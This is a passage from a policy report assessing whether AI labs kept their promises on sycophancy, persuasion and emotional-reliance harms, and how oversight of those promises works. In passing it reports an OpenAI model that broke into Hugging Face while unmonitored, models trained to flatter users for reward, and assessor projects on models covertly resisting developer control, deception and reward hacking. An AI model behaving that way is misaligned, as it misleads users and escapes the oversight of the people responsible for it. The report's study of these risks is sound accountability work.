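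Legal pressure could also make labs less open. The states cite OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face break-in in their complaints, so a lab's lawyers now have a reason to object when its researchers want to publish an unflattering result. The EU's code reduces this problem for serious incidents by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. American lawmakers could offer similar protection for published safety tests, as long as injured users could still sue over the harm itself.

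## Have labs kept their promises on these harms?

Labs have mostly kept their promises to test models for these harms and publish the results, but they have a weaker record on promises to act. OpenAI abandoned its commitment to hold back highly persuasive models, and Anthropic had fixed only part of Claude Fable 5's problem by its next release. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company would block a flattering model.

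### The promises and the record

| Date | Promise | What happened next | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI: measure persuasion, and release only models that score Medium or lower with safeguards | Removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 | Reversed |
| April 2025 | OpenAI: "continue to study the persuasive and relational capabilities of models" | Published research on emotional attachment, but apparently no new measurements of persuasiveness | Partly kept |
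| April 2025 | OpenAI: keep investigating influence operations | Exposed campaigns in August and October 2026 | Kept |
| May 2025 | OpenAI: add sycophancy tests to its release process | Reported an improvement for GPT-5, but no sycophancy score in its October 2025 addendum | Partly kept |
| May 2025 | OpenAI: block launches over behaviour problems, even when user tests look good | No blocked launch has become public | Impossible to tell |
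| September 2025 | Google: assess models against its new manipulation threshold | Assessed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon | Kept |
| October 2025 | OpenAI: test future models for emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies | Reported tests for GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra | Kept so far |
| June 2026 | Anthropic: work on Fable 5's self-harm weaknesses in training | Fable 5.1 improved on one weakness, but its score barely moved | Partly kept |
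| September 2026 | OpenAI: give independent evaluators "employee-like access" | Announced narrower access in November | Partly kept |

#### OpenAI's promises

When OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, it promised in the same passage to keep studying persuasion and relationships. It gave emotional well-being and bias as examples and linked to a study it had already published on each. It has since estimated how many users show signs of attachment and tested new models for emotional reliance, so it has kept its promise on relationships. It may also have kept its promise on persuasion by measuring persuasiveness in private, since it did not promise to publish its findings.

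In May 2025, after withdrawing a flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI made more demanding promises, including one to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It was evidently measuring sycophancy by August, when it reported that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o. But it published no sycophancy score that October, and outsiders can't tell whether every update is now tested for sycophancy.

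OpenAI also promised to block launches over behaviour problems. The lack of any publicly known case is weak evidence that it has broken this promise. Suppose that such problems ought to stop one launch in 20, an invented rate. The chance of no blocked launches would be

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% over ten launches

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 5% over sixty launches

It would therefore prove little if OpenAI blocked no launches for a short time, but it would be suspicious if this continued for a long time. OpenAI could let outsiders check its promise by publishing how many launches its behaviour review had delayed, without describing the unreleased models.

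OpenAI has done better at keeping its promises about mental-health testing. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it was working on better benchmarks for emotional distress, and it published results from new ones less than three months later. It then promised to make emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies part of its standard tests for future models, and later system cards suggest it has. But it promised only to run the tests, so a model could fail them badly without OpenAI breaking its promise.

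#### Google's and Anthropic's promises

Google has kept its promise by assessing two generations of its leading model, although it still hasn't published the score that would trigger an alert. In March 2026, King also announced that Google DeepMind would extend its manipulation research to audio, video, images and AI agents. King gave no deadline, so this work isn't overdue.

Whether Anthropic kept its promise depends on which of its two statements about Fable 5 counts as the promise. It said it was working on the problems in training, and it said a training fix for the most persistent one was "a consideration". Fable 5.1's results fall well short of the first statement but are consistent with the second. Anthropic may have tried hard and failed, which would be a different fault from not trying. Strong results for Fable 5.2 would justify a better verdict.

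These records probably differ partly because some promises are easier to keep than others. A lab that already tests its models can add another set of conversations with little extra work, and readers will notice if the results disappear from the next system card. But a company that blocks a launch can lose a lead over its rivals, and if it goes ahead instead, the public may never learn that the launch should have been blocked.

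### Who inside a lab can enforce a promise?

OpenAI's clearest enforcement rules are in its Preparedness Framework. The company must document its Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can usually obtain a summary of the test results. Any employee can report a suspected breach, and OpenAI promises to investigate and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if it substantiates the report. It also promises to publish its test results and its reasons for releasing a major model.

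These duties concern the framework, which excludes persuasion and emotional dependence. If a tester believed that managers had launched a model despite clear signs that it encouraged delusions, the duty to investigate breaches wouldn't apply, because the launch might break the promise of May 2025 but wouldn't breach the framework. The tester could still try OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, a separate document through which staff report breaches of the framework. But to uphold the complaint, someone would have to decide what counts as a serious enough behaviour problem, which OpenAI has not publicly defined.

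The board's Safety and Security Committee has a wider remit. Coggins and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the committee makes recommendations on critical safety decisions "for all OpenAI projects". The committee can require reports from management, and the board can reverse management's decisions. The committee could therefore ask to see the emotional reliance results before each launch, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any rule requiring it to do so.

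Google's framework requires someone with authority to accept the remaining risk from a model that reaches the manipulation threshold, but it has no such step for emotional dependence.

Anthropic rewrote its app's instructions in response to findings from the policy experts who reviewed Fable 5, so those experts clearly have influence. But the company does not appear to have said whether they could have delayed the model's release.

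#### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with separate leads for biology and cybersecurity (cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Nobody appeared to have lost a job.

OpenAI replied that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team". It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. In both accounts, individual senior staff are responsible for particular risks, so the dispute is mainly about whether a distinct team still exists.

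The change probably had little direct effect on societal harms, because OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework more than a year earlier. The leaders OpenAI listed cover only its three Tracked Categories. The question was about the preparedness team, so this isn't evidence of neglect. But when a company assigns risks by subject, a harm without a named leader can easily become nobody's main job. OpenAI could reduce that danger by naming the person responsible for emotional reliance and saying whether that person can stop a launch.

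### What OpenAI's framework guarantees on paper

Even for the risks it tracks, OpenAI leaves a lot to its chief executive. To examine how much the Preparedness Framework requires, Coggins and colleagues applied affordance theory to its sentences. The theory comes from psychology and concerns the actions that an object makes easier or harder. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate prevents entry.

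They arrived at 21 low-priority risk categories out of 24 by comparing OpenAI's framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository. They judged that the framework includes a request for some research on three of the 21. For the other 18, which include disinformation, unfair discrimination and environmental harm, OpenAI may evaluate its models but isn't asked to.

The researchers then classified how the text treats actions by the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee. They distinguished actions that the text *allows*, actions that it *requests* but that can be avoided, and actions that it *demands* and that cannot be avoided. The other labels were *encourages*, *discourages* and *refuses*.

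Researchers who analysed OpenAI's Preparedness Framework found that it does not require any evaluation, and concluded that it does not guarantee any risk mitigation. The chief executive appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, can reject their advice and can make decisions without them. OpenAI says the group does not have the ability to "filibuster". The board can step in, but the researchers classified this as a request rather than a requirement because the text does not oblige the board to act.

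They also criticised a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. To use the clause, OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The public acknowledgement would at least let outsiders see that OpenAI had used the clause.

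#### Objections to judging a policy by its wording

The method partly determines the main result. The researchers concluded that the framework demands nothing, in part because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no company policy could demand anything, so the finding cannot distinguish a strict policy from a lax one. A law can also give a document force that its wording lacks, as California's SB 53 does for frameworks on catastrophic risk.

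Some of the classifications are also debatable. Coggins and colleagues say that OpenAI *encourages* releasing models with Medium capabilities because it dropped the Medium level from its framework. But OpenAI's previous rules already permitted those releases, so "allows" seems a better label. The researchers' statement that the chief executive co-leads the board committee relies on a 2024 announcement. By November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described the committee as independent.

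A company can also do more than its policy requires. OpenAI tested for emotional reliance even though its framework did not require it. It also slowed work on Astra when it could not rule out a Critical capability, although its leaders were free to overrule their safety advisers. But even a sound policy does not protect against harm if staff misjudge a model. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

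Coggins and colleagues analysed one document and three groups of decision-makers, and they acknowledge that they did not systematically study how the framework interacts with regulation or politics. Their approach is still useful because a policy's wording determines what a company can do under pressure without breaking its commitments.

By this measure, the promises about societal harms are weaker than the framework, which at least specifies who gives advice, who decides and who can reverse the decision. OpenAI's promise to block launches specifies none of these, and Anthropic's "consideration" is compatible with almost any outcome. A better version of OpenAI's promise might let a named official delay a launch for a week if three testers independently reported the same problem. After that week, managers could still overrule the official, but only in writing.

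### What embedded assessors may examine

Outside assessors now work inside both companies with access the public lacks. They mostly study whether models are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developer did not intend, and whether the developer would notice. None appears to be assigned to check for emotional dependence or mental-health harm.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their findings. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

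METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers alignment, whether a company's AI agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the third. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers advance faster. METR had the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

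A similar review of Claude's conversations about self-harm might need fewer redactions. Publishing the failure rate would hardly help a rival build a more capable model, although the conversations could contain private details about users.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. The company announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of the four projects in more detail, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) compares all four with Altman's pledge.

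| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly resist their developer's control, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Sets its own priorities within that run |
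| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without properly doing the task) | Six weeks from early December |

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, comes closest to examining the harms that OpenAI's framework leaves out. It will assess how well OpenAI's tests capture manipulation by the model itself, which might include making users feel guilty for ending a conversation. But OpenAI chooses which tests Transluce sees, and those tests may cover only manipulation in work settings, such as a model misleading an engineer about a failed task.

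Transluce can ask for more access, and it will report what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. If it asked for the emotional reliance tests, the public would learn whether OpenAI agreed to share them. Transluce is not accepting payment for the pilot. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive an unredacted version of its findings. This would give a body that can question management a rare outside view of a subject related to these harms.

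#### Is this the access that OpenAI promised?

The assessors' access falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

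Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI created it voluntarily and the assessors were credible, but judged that it did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI seems to have partly kept that commitment. The current assessments are pilots, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller one in early 2027.

Conversations with employees would be especially valuable for assessing societal harms. An assessor who saw only GPT-4o's test scores in April 2025 would have missed its testers' unease. Under the current terms, Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

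These terms are still better than those of a few months earlier. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post. OpenAI can now ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

#### Could assessors take on these harms?

OpenAI has long sought outside help mainly with severe risks. For GPT-5, it listed external assessments of autonomy, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. Its newer plans focus on similar risks. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to check its safety cases and test whether its safeguards prevent misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

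One item in those plans could extend to sycophancy. OpenAI wants assessors to ask whether its training methods encourage deception or reward hacking. A model that learns to flatter users to get a thumbs-up is arguably doing both, since it collects the reward without giving good advice. An assessor with access to training records could check how much weight user ratings now carry in training.

An assessor who is good at catching a model that hides its intentions may know little about loneliness or eating disorders. To assess emotional reliance, OpenAI could add a fifth team, made up of clinicians and social scientists, and give it the private test conversations and the detector's error rates. Privacy would be a bigger obstacle than for the existing teams, because the most useful evidence comes from intimate conversations. The team could work with invented or thoroughly anonymised examples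 and ask OpenAI to run the analysis on the originals.

### What safety indexes can check

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, covers both current harms and more extreme dangers in its AI Safety Index. Few other outside checks regularly cover both. But the index compares companies with each other at a particular moment, so a lab could break a promise and still score well because its rivals were worse.

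The index also relies partly on what companies choose to report. For the 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked labs which organisations had tested their models before release and which broad areas of risk the tests covered. OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and said these groups provided extra validation for "key risks". That answer does not show whether any of them tested for emotional dependence.

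The institute could ask more pointed questions in its next survey. It could quote each lab's promises and ask how many launches the lab delayed because testers objected, and how many dependent users it now estimates it has. A lab could decline to answer, but the institute publishes the responses, so readers would see that it had declined.
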